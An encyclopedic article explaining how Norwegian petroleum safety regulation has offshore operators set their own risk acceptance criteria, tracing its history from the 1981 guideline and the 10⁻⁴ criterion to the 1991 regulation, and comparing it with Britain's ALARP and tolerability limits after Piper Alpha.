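# Operator-set risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian petroleum safety regulation

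## What a risk acceptance criterion is and who can set it

Norwegian law requires the operator of each offshore oil or gas field to set its own upper limits for the risk of a major accident. The operator is the company that runs the field on behalf of all the licence holders and is responsible for its daily safety. It calculates the risk on its platforms, compares the results with its limits, and must look for ways to reduce the risk further even when the results fall within them. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), a state agency called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024, supervises the work.

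Although a limit ordinarily binds because someone else has set it, Norwegian petroleum safety regulation has the operator set the limit that it, the regulator and the workforce use to judge its risk. How this arrangement could work depends on what the limit is for and what else the law requires.

### The basic terms

A risk acceptance criterion is a limit, set in advance, against which analysts compare the result of a risk analysis. For example, an operator might decide that no job on its platforms may carry a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand define acceptable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society and of the enterprise. They also cite a Norwegian standard that requires the criteria to be set before the analysis,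 so someone has to choose the limit rather than derive it from the analysis. In Norway, the criterion marks the upper limit of acceptable risk, according to the official guideline to Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*.

A major accident is an acute event, such as a large spill, fire or explosion, that immediately or later causes several serious injuries or deaths, serious harm to the environment or major financial loss. For example, a gas leak that ignites and kills part of the crew is a major accident, but a fall that breaks one worker's leg is not.

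A quantitative risk analysis estimates how often accidents of given kinds will happen and what their consequences would be. *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"; Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation commissioned by the Norwegian regulator, describes how analysts treat a leak from a riser, the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. The analysts take the leak frequency from records of similar risers and multiply it by the number of risers on the platform. Then they trace the branches of what could happen next, depending on whether the leak ignites, whether the fire spreads and whether people can still reach the lifeboats. Multiplying the leak frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the yearly frequency of that outcome. Operators must keep these analyses up to date while the platform is in use and adapt them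 to any changes they make (Havtil, 2024).

The result must be expressed as a risk measure to be compared with a limit. One common measure is the fatal accident rate (FAR), the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. A platform with 100 people on board around the clock has 876,000 hours of exposure a year. A FAR of 10 then means 0.088 expected deaths a year, or about one every 11 years.

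Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given person, or a person in a given job, dies in an accident. An offshore worker typically spends 2,920 hours a year, a third of the year, on the installation, so at a FAR of 10 the individual risk is about one in 3,400. Haugen and Rausand list a FAR of 10 and an individual risk of one in 1,000 per year as examples of maximum values for personnel. For a worker with these hours, the second limit is less strict, because it corresponds to a FAR of about 34. But a FAR for the whole platform is an average, and a few people in dangerous jobs can face a much higher risk without raising the average much. A single FAR limit therefore does not protect everyone on board, and Norwegian operators must also set limits for groups at particular risk.

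Abrahamsen and colleagues write most such measures in one general form:

R = c · E[Y | K]

Here Y is the harm, E its expected value, c a scaling constant, and K the knowledge on which the analysts base the expectation. For the FAR, Y is the number of deaths and c is 100 million divided by the hours of exposure. For individual risk, Y is 1 if the person dies and 0 otherwise, and c is 1. A numerical risk acceptance criterion has the form R < R₀, and whoever sets the criterion picks R₀. Because R depends on K, two teams with different data, models or assumptions can arrive at different values of R for the same platform. "Strength of knowledge" means how good those data, models and assumptions are.

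Some limits concern the platform's main safety functions, which must survive an accident so that people can escape. Under the Norwegian regulations, these include at least one escape route from every area where people may be, the load-bearing structure, safe areas, the rooms from which the crew fights the accident, and the ability to stop an accident from spreading and injuring people who were not near it.

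### The two jobs of a safety regime

Norwegian petroleum law makes many general demands about safety. Operations must be prudent, companies must reduce risk, and the level of safety must keep developing. Abrahamsen and colleagues reduce these demands to two. A regime must secure a minimum level of protection for people, the environment and property, and it must bring about improvements beyond that minimum. They use "level" broadly, without implying a number.

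A limit is a suitable way to secure a minimum level of safety because the operator cannot trade it against other goals. An operator designing a platform weighs safety against cost, production and time. Without a limit, a large enough gain could justify almost any risk to a few people, even practically certain harm. A risk acceptance criterion limits the risk that anyone may have to bear, and the operator must meet it whatever the cost. It rests on the ethical view that nobody should face a risk above a certain size, however much others stand to gain.

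A limit is also a poor tool for improving safety, because it only sorts results into pass and fail. A platform just inside the limit passes as fully as one far inside it, and once the operator has met the limit, the limit itself gives no reason to spend more on safety. Abrahamsen and colleagues sketch a criterion that tightens on a schedule, requiring the FAR to fall by a fixed percentage every year, but they add that nobody had introduced one. The usual tool for improvement is a different kind of test.

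### The ALARP test

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, the operator must carry out a safety measure unless the operator shows that the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk the measure removes.

This reverses the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an engineer who wants an extra fire wall has to show that the wall is worth the money. Under ALARP, the wall goes in by default, and anyone who wants to leave it out has to show that its cost grossly exceeds its benefit.

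Suppose, for example, that the wall costs 6 million kroner and lowers the expected number of deaths over the platform's life by 0.1, so that it costs 60 million kroner per death averted. According to Haugen and Rausand, the Norwegian industry standard NORSOK Z-013 indicates a value of 20 to 100 million kroner for preventing one death. The wall would fail an ordinary analysis that used the lowest value in that range, since 60 million is more than 20 million.

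An ALARP assessment also needs a figure for how large the excess must be. The Irish petroleum safety regulator, CER, expresses this figure in its *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* as a multiple of the reference value, called the "gross disproportion factor". Haugen and Rausand report that the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), specifies a factor of ten when the risk is close to the upper limit. With that factor, the operator could refuse to build the wall only if it cost more than 200 million kroner per death averted, so the operator has to build it. HSE regards cost-benefit analysis as one of several considerations, so the arithmetic does not settle everything.

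ALARP can drive improvement because what it requires changes over time. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the British regulator HSE describes a continuing duty to review both the risks and the possible measures, since new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A detector that costs too much this year may be affordable in ten years, and the operator could then no longer use its cost to justify not installing it. Where several measures are reasonably practicable, the operator must implement all of them and may not choose a much cheaper option that protects people less.

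ALARP alone, though, would not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Abrahamsen and colleagues imagine a company that presents a single design and rejects every improvement to it because the cost would be grossly unreasonable. The company might be right about the costs, but the design could still be too dangerous to use, and an upper limit on risk would rule it out.

Norwegian law therefore requires both. Its regulations require operators to reduce risk beyond the minimum as far as possible, provided the costs are "not significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction achieved", in Havtil's English wording. The regulations do not use the term ALARP, but Abrahamsen and colleagues treat this requirement as the ALARP principle. If too little is known about the effects of a solution, the operator must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Operators in Norway must always consider further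 measures, whereas the British system has a region of risk so low that companies need not look for them.

### Kinds of criteria

People in the industry use the word "criterion" for several different things. The table gives an example of each, adapted from Abrahamsen and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical criterion | Calculated FAR at most 10 | That the risk analysis gives a FAR of 10 or less |
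| Qualitative criterion | No riskier than established practice | By argument, that the risk is no higher, taking in probability, knowledge, uncertainty and robustness |
| Process criterion | ALARP carried out | That it searched for risk-reducing measures according to set guidelines and judged each by the ALARP test |
| Design requirement | A fire wall of at least class H-0 between main areas where oil or gas could burn | That the wall belongs to the class |

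Abrahamsen and colleagues reserve the term "risk acceptance criterion" for numerical and qualitative criteria, because only these relate directly to the results of a risk analysis. A requirement for a certain class of fire wall would not qualify, because an inspector can check the wall's class without calculating risk.

The qualitative criterion works well as long as no hazard has become worse. If a new design raises the risk of explosion and lowers the risk of ship collision, the comparison needs a common scale, which a number provides. An operator can also combine the two kinds of criterion by requiring a FAR below 10 and sufficient strength of knowledge behind the calculation.

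Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) draws a related distinction between goal-based and prescriptive duties. Goal-based duties usually rest on some test of reasonableness and leave the method to the company. Prescriptive duties may set a fixed numerical limit or the means of compliance. ALARP is goal-based and the fire wall class is prescriptive. A numerical limit that a company writes for itself fits neither category neatly, because the law sets the goal and the company turns it into a number that it must then obey.

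One important Norwegian limit has features of both a risk acceptance criterion and a design requirement. The state requires operators to design platforms so that no accident load or natural load with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 or more causes the loss of a main safety function. The loads include heat, smoke, explosion, impact and extreme weather. Engineers call this the 10⁻⁴ criterion. It contains a probability, and operators use it as an upper limit when they assess the results of their risk analyses. But it concerns escape routes and the steel structure, and it contains no figure for deaths or injuries. For that reason, Abrahamsen and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a risk acceptance criterion, and note that many people call it a design criterion.

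### Who fixes the limit

The state can set risk acceptance criteria. Dutch rules on land use near hazardous plants cap the yearly risk of death for members of the public at one in a million, and require accidents that kill ten or more people to happen less than once in 100,000 years. Neighbouring Flanders allows such accidents ten times as often. The two governments have access to the same science but set R₀ differently, as one would expect if the choice rests on value judgements. In Britain, too, the regulator publishes the limits.

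The company can also set the criteria. Norway justifies this by the principle of internal control, under which a company is responsible for meeting the safety requirements and documenting that it does, while the state supervises its management system. One can argue that an operator with full responsibility for daily safety should also decide how much risk is acceptable, put the decision in writing and answer for it. The state still prescribes which risks the criteria must cover and remains accountable to society for what counts as safe enough.

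The state can also set the limit for some risks and leave the rest to the company. Abrahamsen and colleagues list Danish oil and gas as a case where both set criteria. Norway belongs in the same group, although writers usually present it as the country where companies set the limits. Abrahamsen and colleagues also contrast Norway with Britain and the Netherlands on this basis, but they note that the Norwegian regulator specifies some criteria.

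The Norwegian state has set the 10⁻⁴ criterion and also requires that waves with a yearly probability above one in 100 not reach areas where people stay or where safety-critical equipment stands. The operator must set its own limit for the loss of main safety functions, which can be stricter than the state's requirement but not looser. The operator also sets the limits for acute pollution, damage to third parties and deaths among personnel. The regulations contain no corresponding number for the risk that a worker dies.

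## From a state guideline to limits set by operators, 1970s to 1991

In 1981, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, the state regulator until the end of 2003, issued a guideline containing the first numerical limit on major accident risk in Norwegian petroleum regulation. Ten years later, a regulation required operators to set their own limits. By then Norway had changed its whole approach to offshore safety, after a decade of detailed rules and frequent fatal accidents.

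### Detailed rules and yearly deaths

Companies began drilling on the Norwegian continental shelf in the mid-1960s under a law of only six sections, and the authorities added the detail by decree. Øystein Berg, then the regulator's deputy director, described these rules in a paper in the US National Bureau of Standards' workshop proceedings, *Application of Risk Analysis to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (1985). A decree on exploration and drilling, revised in 1975, had 121 sections. Fixed production platforms had hardly any written rules until a decree of 123 sections came into force in 1976. Eight agencies, including those for shipping, public health, civil aviation and telecommunications, supervised compliance with the drilling decree and issued further regulations for their own fields. The rules for mobile rigs and fixed platforms differed so much that an operator could not readily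 use an existing rig to drill production wells.

Abrahamsen and colleagues describe these rules as unsystematic and partly inconsistent. The detailed and sometimes conflicting requirements held back new technology and took extensive inspection to enforce. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, people also came to see responsibility as partly transferred to the authorities. If a state inspector checks each item against a state rule, a company can easily treat a passed inspection as proof that it has done enough.

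Fatal accidents occurred on the Norwegian shelf every year from 1974 to 1978. In 1975 a riser failed on the Ekofisk A platform and caused an explosion and a fire. Three men died during the evacuation when their escape capsule fell into the sea. In 1977 a well on Ekofisk B blew out and spilled a large amount of oil, though nobody died. The authorities concluded that Norway had done too little research on offshore safety and started a programme that spent 153 million kroner on 282 projects between 1978 and 1983.

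### The Alexander Kielland accident

In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized, killing 123 people. The accident remains the deadliest in the Norwegian petroleum industry.

The platform floated on five columns, braced by steel tubes. According to *Development of accidental collapse limit state criteria for offshore structures* (Moan, 2009), one brace broke from fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. This overloaded five other braces, which also broke. The platform lost a column, water flooded into the deck, and the platform capsized. Moan attributes the first break to an abnormal fabrication defect, a lack of fatigue checks in the design, and inadequate inspection.

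The accident exposed a weakness in checking a platform part by part. Inspection had failed to stop a defect in one brace, and the platform could not survive the loss of that brace. Berg wrote in the National Bureau of Standards proceedings that existing codes covered everyday reliability and the failure of single components but contained no procedures or criteria for controlling major accidents. A platform could therefore meet many requirements without anyone having checked what would happen if one part failed. In 1984, according to Moan, Norwegian rules first included a numerical test of whether a damaged structure would survive.

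The report on the accident to the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, reviewed the whole system of control. The authorities could instead have kept the detailed rules and made them stricter, since a fatigue check or a better inspection might have caught the crack. Berg lists the report's main policies: one safety standard for mobile and fixed installations, fewer agencies, more requirements that state a function, further development of internal control, and an early safety evaluation of every type of installation.

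Abrahamsen and colleagues call the accident a paradigm shift and trace the 1985 reform back to it. However, some of the reform's ideas predated the accident. The regulator had issued its first guideline on internal control in June 1979, and it had a separate reason for wanting companies to analyse major accidents early.

### The 1981 guideline

That reason was a dispute over the Statfjord A platform. Torkell Gjerstad, the head of a Norwegian risk consultancy, describes it in a paper in Simiu's *Reliability of Offshore Operations* (1992). Earlier Norwegian fields had separate platforms for living quarters. Statfjord A put drilling, processing and living quarters on one platform, and the operator, Mobil, intended to copy the design for Statfjord B and C. The regulator ordered Mobil to reconsider. The new design had longer decks, which put the living quarters farther from the oil and gas. The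 change was expensive, and critics complained that the regulator had objected only after the design was final. To avoid another conflict like this, the regulator started a project to make operators consider major accidents while they could still change the design cheaply. It sent a draft to the industry in 1980, and the response was largely negative.

The regulator issued the final guideline on 1 September 1981. Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* ("Reflections of a practitioner in academia"), dates the practical introduction of risk acceptance criteria on the Norwegian shelf to that day.

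Under the guideline, the operator took its proposed platform and considered nine types of accident:

- blowouts
- fires
- explosions and similar incidents
- falling objects
- ship and helicopter collisions
- earthquakes
- extreme weather
- other relevant accidents
- relevant combinations of these

It then specified "design accidental events", the worst accidents the platform would have to withstand, and expressed them as loads, such as a certain heat for a certain time. Under these loads, at least one escape route from central areas normally had to stay usable for an hour. The shelter areas had to stay intact until people could evacuate safely, and the main structure had to keep standing for a specified time. If the platform passed, an accident would not endanger people outside the immediate vicinity of the fire or explosion, but the test did not cover people within it.

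No platform can withstand every conceivable accident, so the operator could leave the most improbable ones out of the design. But for each accident type, the total probability of the excluded events that would destroy a given safety function could not exceed 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, per year.

Suppose an analyst finds three sizes of fire that would block every escape route on a proposed platform. The largest has a yearly probability of one in 50,000, the next of one in 20,000 and the smallest of one in 2,000. The two largest have a combined probability of 0.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the designer may ignore them. The smallest has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the designer must protect an escape route against it or make such fires rarer. The decision does not depend on how many people the two largest fires would kill. The guideline expressly left out the calculation of residual risk, meaning the probability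 and consequences of the accidents that could still happen.

The limit for each type also implies a limit for all types together. If pᵢ is the yearly probability that excluded events of type i destroy a given function, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉ ≤ 9 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.0009

which is just under 10⁻³, or one in 1,000 per year. Abrahamsen and colleagues accordingly describe the guideline as requiring a total risk below 10⁻³, and Cox (1990), in *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations*, gives roughly the same figure. The guideline itself stated only the limit for each type. The total is also less exact than it looks, because two of the nine types are open-ended categories. And since the limit applied to each function separately, the probability of losing at least one of the three functions could exceed 10⁻³ if different accidents destroyed different functions.

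Gjerstad reports that the estimated frequency of losing a function was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year for most platform designs. Gjerstad applied this frequency to 150 platforms in the North Sea, which gives 0.075 losses a year, or about one every 13 years.

The regulator had presented 10⁻⁴ as an order of magnitude to aim for, because many of the probabilities could not be calculated in detail from the available data. It considered engineering judgement, experience and historical data normally sufficient. The figure appeared in the guideline's section on methods, while the section headed "Acceptance criteria" contained no probabilities and listed requirements such as those for escape routes, shelter and structure. The industry nevertheless came to treat 10⁻⁴ as the acceptance criterion, which Gjerstad saw as a possible sign that companies needed a common limit. Many studies then concentrated on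 the frequencies of the excluded events and neglected the loads that the platform should withstand, which Gjerstad called a numbers game. The working hours per study also fell from around 2,000 to as few as 400 or 500, and Gjerstad did not think that greater efficiency explained the whole difference.

Platform designs did improve. Cox contrasts Statfjord A, which had a squarish, cluttered layout and conventional lifeboats, with the later Gullfaks A, which was elongated to keep hazardous areas away from the living quarters and had straight escape routes at several levels, blast-resistant fire walls and free-fall lifeboats. But the regulator had already required longer decks on Statfjord B and C before the guideline existed, so the number in the guideline cannot explain all of the improvement. The value of the analysis itself is clearer in the case of a gas platform that was among the first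 to undergo it. The study found that an accident in the process area could spread to a pipeline shutdown valve on the deck above, and proposed moving the valve lower down.

### Where the number came from

Sources disagree about the origin of the 10⁻⁴ criterion. Abrahamsen and colleagues rely on a talk that Odd Tveit gave in 2014 at the anniversary of a Norwegian safety association. Tveit said the criterion, which is applied to fires and explosions, came from the "100-year wave" and the "10,000-year wave", which have yearly probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. In his account, the regulator got the two terms from Veritas, a classification society (a company that checks ships and offshore structures against technical standards). Moan explains that Norwegian structural engineers do use these two levels. They design for ordinary strength against loads with a yearly probability of 10⁻² and check that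 the platform survives rarer loads at 10⁻⁴.

In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance limits?"), Vinnem (2021) does not recognise this link to Veritas and instead credits a research project in the regulator's own safety department after the Kielland accident. Vinnem adds that numerical limits were older than this project. In the early 1970s, a 60-page Norwegian booklet on risk analysis had proposed upper limits for the frequency of deaths. Gjerstad also credits a project by the regulator, but says the Statfjord dispute led to it.

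These accounts partly answer different questions, since Vinnem and Gjerstad explain who produced the guideline and Tveit explains why it contained this number. The regulator's staff could have written the guideline themselves and used a number that structural engineers already knew. Gjerstad wrote only ten years after the guideline appeared, which favours the Statfjord dispute as the starting point. The evidence for why 10⁻⁴ was chosen is thinner, because it rests on a talk from 33 years later.

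### Internal control and the reform of 1985

In 1985 Norway replaced the legal basis for offshore safety. A new Petroleum Act replaced the law of 1963, and new safety regulations replaced the production decree of 1976. Internal control, until then covered by a guideline, got its own regulations. Ingrid Aarstad, who worked for the regulator, summarises these changes in a conference paper, *The Norwegian Regulations Concerning Risk Assessment and Their Implications in Emergency Planning* (Aarstad, 1990).

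Internal control changed state inspection from what Berg called "equipment control" to "system control". Instead of testing a valve themselves, the regulator's staff would now read the company's procedures and records, examine how it made sure that competent people tested its valves, and check a sample. The company had to describe its control system in a document that bound it in relation to the authorities. A unit without responsibility for operations had to supervise the system and be able to report to a higher level of management. The state's own checks only supplemented the company's control.

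The state also had a practical motive, because its resources for inspection were limited. Berg reported that internal control had greatly reduced the regulator's detailed work, and that the regulator had the impression it had made fixed platforms safer. Berg also warned that the authorities might return to a less flexible system if companies did not develop internal control that others could trust.

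The reform also changed the content of the rules, which would increasingly state a goal and let the company decide how to meet it. An older rule might specify a type of lifeboat, while a goal-based rule would require that everyone on board can get away safely in an accident. Aarstad's reasons for the change are that every platform is unique and that companies can use new technology if they may choose their own solutions.

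Goal-based rules do not specify how much risk is acceptable. According to Gjerstad's paper in Simiu, the authorities had implicitly set the level of risk when they wrote detailed technical requirements. Once they stated only goals, someone had to set that level explicitly.

### The 1991 regulation

The regulator began revising its detailed rules in 1988, and in 1991 it issued 14 new goal-based regulations. One of them, on risk analysis, required operators for the first time to establish safety objectives and risk acceptance criteria, and to ensure through systematic analysis that they met them. Operators had to set the criteria before the analysis and tell their employees the results. The regulation contained no numerical target. According to Vinnem, the requirement to set limits has in practice stayed the same since.

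In 1983, a project under the state's research programme, with participants from the authorities, operators and engineering companies, published a model for managing safety in new developments. In the model, those running a development derive its safety objectives from those of the operating company, turn them into acceptance criteria such as risk targets, and compare the calculated risk with the criteria. The 1991 regulation made similar steps compulsory.

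It also reversed Norway's position. At the American workshop in 1984, participants had named Norway as the country where companies used risk analysis to show that they met the state's numerical targets. Now the state asked companies to set the targets, just after the inquiry into the British Piper Alpha disaster had recommended that the regulator set such targets.

According to Gjerstad, the main reason the regulator gave was that senior managers would have to take part in deciding how much risk to accept. When the state sets the limit, a specialist can compare a result with it and file the report without any manager making a decision. The regulator had seen similar cases. Aarstad writes that some companies had ordered risk analyses to satisfy the authorities, with no intention of using them, and that isolated specialists had sometimes done the work. The regulator hoped that a company would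 take the analysis more seriously if it had to choose and defend its own limit.

Flexibility was another reason, because a single number set by the state could not suit every analysis or installation. Aarstad explains that suitable criteria depend on the type of analysis and on what is at risk, and can differ between installations or change during an installation's life.

The regulator had also seen in the 1970s that detailed rules led people to regard the state as responsible for safety. A state limit on risk could have had the same effect. After an accident, an operator whose platform met the limit could have said that the state had approved the risk. Aarstad does not put the fear in these words, but it follows from the principle of internal control.

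Gjerstad reports that companies feared a kind of competition over criteria in which the authorities could play one company off against another. The regulator had earlier said that all installations should be equally safe, yet companies could now choose different limits. Unions were unlikely to accept a higher risk on their own platform than on others. Choosing a workable limit was also difficult. Several operators had decided that drilling and producing at the same time must not be riskier than doing one after the other. They could hardly meet this criterion, because the drilling crew would always face some added risk from production, and the production crew from drilling. Gjerstad expected companies to need several years of trial and revision, although the regulation required them to fix their criteria before each analysis.

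Aarstad conceded that it might look naive to let an operator define acceptable risk for itself, but answered that operators would have no choice about the minimum level of safety. The authorities would still have the task of expressing how much risk society accepts, and other, more detailed regulations would "most probably" define the limits beyond which a risk was unacceptable. The regulator also told the industry that it could moderate any company whose criteria were out of line. Today the state sets such a numerical limit for the main safety functions but not for deaths among workers.

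## The British alternative after Piper Alpha: limits published by the regulator

On 6 July 1988, a leak of condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas, exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people, more than any other accident in the offshore oil and gas industry. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil and gas into pipelines that fed the fire. Many of the dead had gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke.

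Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, about a third of which concerned evacuation, escape and rescue. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also began to replace detailed rules with goals and required a "safety case" for each installation. In this document, the company argues that it has its major accident risks under control.

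The new British rules borrowed heavily from Norway. According to Vinnem, people informally called them "Lex Ognedal", after Magne Ognedal, the Norwegian regulator's head of safety. Both countries made the company responsible for safety and for documenting it, but Norway told operators in 1991 to choose their own risk limits, while in Britain the regulator published them.

### What a safety case must demonstrate

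The first safety case regulations date from 1992. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995) report in *HSE assessment of explosion risk analysis in offshore safety cases* that HSE assessed around 250 cases in two years. They focus on the parts of explosion analysis that made the cases hardest to assess and accept, which suggests that acceptance was more than a formality.

The current version is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. It came into force on 19 July 2015, according to HSE's guidance, and implements a European Union directive that followed the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The directive is largely modelled on the British regime but also covers risks to the environment. HSE and a government minister now act jointly as the authority that receives the safety case, and a company may not operate an installation until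 they accept the case.

In the safety case, the company must demonstrate that:

- its management system will ensure that it complies with the law and manages its contractors satisfactorily
- it has adequate arrangements for audits
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has evaluated the risks of such accidents and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them

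None of these points requires the company to set a risk acceptance criterion. The requirement to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats this phrase and ALARP as the same test. A company that describes its hazards accurately but leaves out a reasonably practicable measure has therefore not shown that it complies with the law.

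The authority also learns about a new platform before construction. A schedule to the 2015 regulations requires the company to summarise, in its design notification, the other designs it considered. The Norwegian guideline of 1981 was also meant to catch problems at this early stage.

### Three regions of risk

HSE first developed its limits for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. According to HSE's document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, first published in 1988, Layfield believed that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. A published document would give the public, experts and Parliament something to respond to. The Norwegian regulator left the limits to companies because it wanted senior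 managers to take part in the decision. Limits in a company's own documents may achieve this, but they give the public much less to discuss.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the nuclear framework to workplace hazards in general and divides risk into three regions. In the unacceptable region, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided the company assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically. Risks in the broadly acceptable region resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further action.

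HSE gives these figures for the boundaries:

| Boundary | Yearly probability | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | Death of an individual worker |
| Unacceptable to tolerable | 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| Unacceptable to tolerable | 1 in 5,000 | A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more |
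| Tolerable to broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | Death of an individual, whether a worker or a member of the public |

HSE's upper limits for individual risk are 10⁻³ per year for workers and 10⁻⁴ for the public. Norwegian reports do not always reproduce them correctly. Vinnem gives them as average individual risks of 10⁻³ per year for new installations and 10⁻⁴ for existing ones, which would oddly allow a new platform to be ten times as dangerous as an old one. HSE applies the limit for workers to every sizeable group of workers who face the risk for much of their careers, not to the average for everyone on board, so a low risk to the catering staff cannot make up for a high risk to the drilling crew.

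One in 1,000 per year is a high risk, equivalent to a chance of death of about one in 25 over 40 years. It is more than three times the risk a typical offshore worker faces at a FAR of 10. HSE writes that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was one in 14,564, about a fifteenth of the limit. A single year's statistics are poor evidence about rare disasters, but HSE also explains that it derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control and that most British industries do much better.

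The figure for 50 deaths comes from studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable once the companies had made improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a dam burst or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE does not rely only on the numbers at the lower end either. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering their tenants by not paying for simple safety checks.

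### The limit for the temporary refuge

HSE's older offshore guidance uses the same limit of one in 1,000 per year for individual workers and adds another for the temporary refuge. This is a protected place, often in the living quarters, where people can gather while those in charge assess the emergency and prepare an evacuation. The company states how long the refuge will withstand an accident, and the frequency of accidents that destroy it sooner should not exceed the order of one in 1,000 per year. The Cullen inquiry had recommended that the regulator set targets of this kind after people died in Piper Alpha's living quarters.

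The British figure covers all accidents together, whereas the Norwegian 10⁻⁴ criterion applies to each type separately. With the nine accident types of the 1981 guideline, the Norwegian total for one safety function came to 9 × 10⁻⁴, almost the same as the British limit. The two rules can still lead to different decisions. Suppose the yearly probability that a refuge is destroyed is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for fires and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for all other accidents together. The total of 7 × 10⁻⁴ is within the British limit, although the company must still show that the risk is ALARP. Under the Norwegian criterion, the designer would have to reduce the risk from fires, whatever the total.

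### Gross disproportion

British courts developed the test of gross disproportion long before anyone applied it to oil platforms. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner who was killed when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The employer pointed to the cost of shoring up all its roadways. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes the duty only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

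The judgment did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE's general principles do not define it either. In its approach to ALARP decisions, HSE gave its inspectors a way to estimate it:

disproportion factor = (net cost of the measure ÷ deaths prevented) ÷ value of preventing one death

HSE put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million. The company must subtract its own gains, such as lower spending on replacing damaged equipment, from the cost of a safety measure.

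Suppose a blast wall costs £5 million, saves £1 million in expected damage and prevents 0.5 expected deaths over the platform's life. The net cost is £4 million, or £8 million per death prevented, so the factor is 8. At the boundary of the unacceptable region, HSE expected a factor of at least 10 before a company could reject a measure, so the company would have to build the wall. Near the broadly acceptable region, a factor of 1 or 2 could be enough, so the company could probably reject it. Between these two points, inspectors used their professional judgement.

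The upper limit also affects platforms whose risk is well below it, because the closer a platform's risk is to the limit, the more the company has to spend to prevent a death.

HSE has since withdrawn the note containing these factors. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines and moving the tolerability framework to web pages, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

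Many decisions do not require this calculation. Inspectors first check whether the company follows relevant good practice, as found in codes, recognised standards and HSE guidance, and they treat this as the minimum whatever the calculated risk. If good practice fully covers a hazard, the company does not have to calculate the risk and the costs, because those who established the practice have already considered them. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which the British offshore industry association OGUK wrote for its members, follows the same logic. Companies can rely on good practice for familiar decisions, but they need engineering risk assessment where there is more uncertainty, and a precautionary approach where the technology is new or the stakes are very high.

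### Whether Britain sets criteria at all

Norwegian reviewers disagree about how the British limits compare with Norway's criteria. Haugen and Rausand list HSE's figure for 50 deaths next to Norway's 10⁻⁴ criterion, as limits from two regulators. Abrahamsen and colleagues contrast Britain, where the authorities set the limits, with Norway, where companies do. Vinnem considers their comparison with other countries rather superficial and points out that the British regulations do not require anyone to establish criteria. Vinnem describes the British regime as based on ALARP, with an upper limit that nobody may ever exceed. Fløttum's *Erfaringer med akseptkriterier i engineering* ("Experience with acceptance criteria in engineering", 2021) describes the Australian regime, which copied the British one, as having no absolute limit for tolerable risk.

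Much of the disagreement arises because the reviewers have different documents in mind. The safety case regulations contain no limit on the risk of death, but HSE's guidance does. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks. It also allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue for exceptional reasons, so Vinnem's description of the upper limit is too strict. But the limit of one in 1,000 per year is still fixed in advance, and analysts compare their results with it. In that sense, Britain has a risk acceptance criterion, though it is not legally binding.

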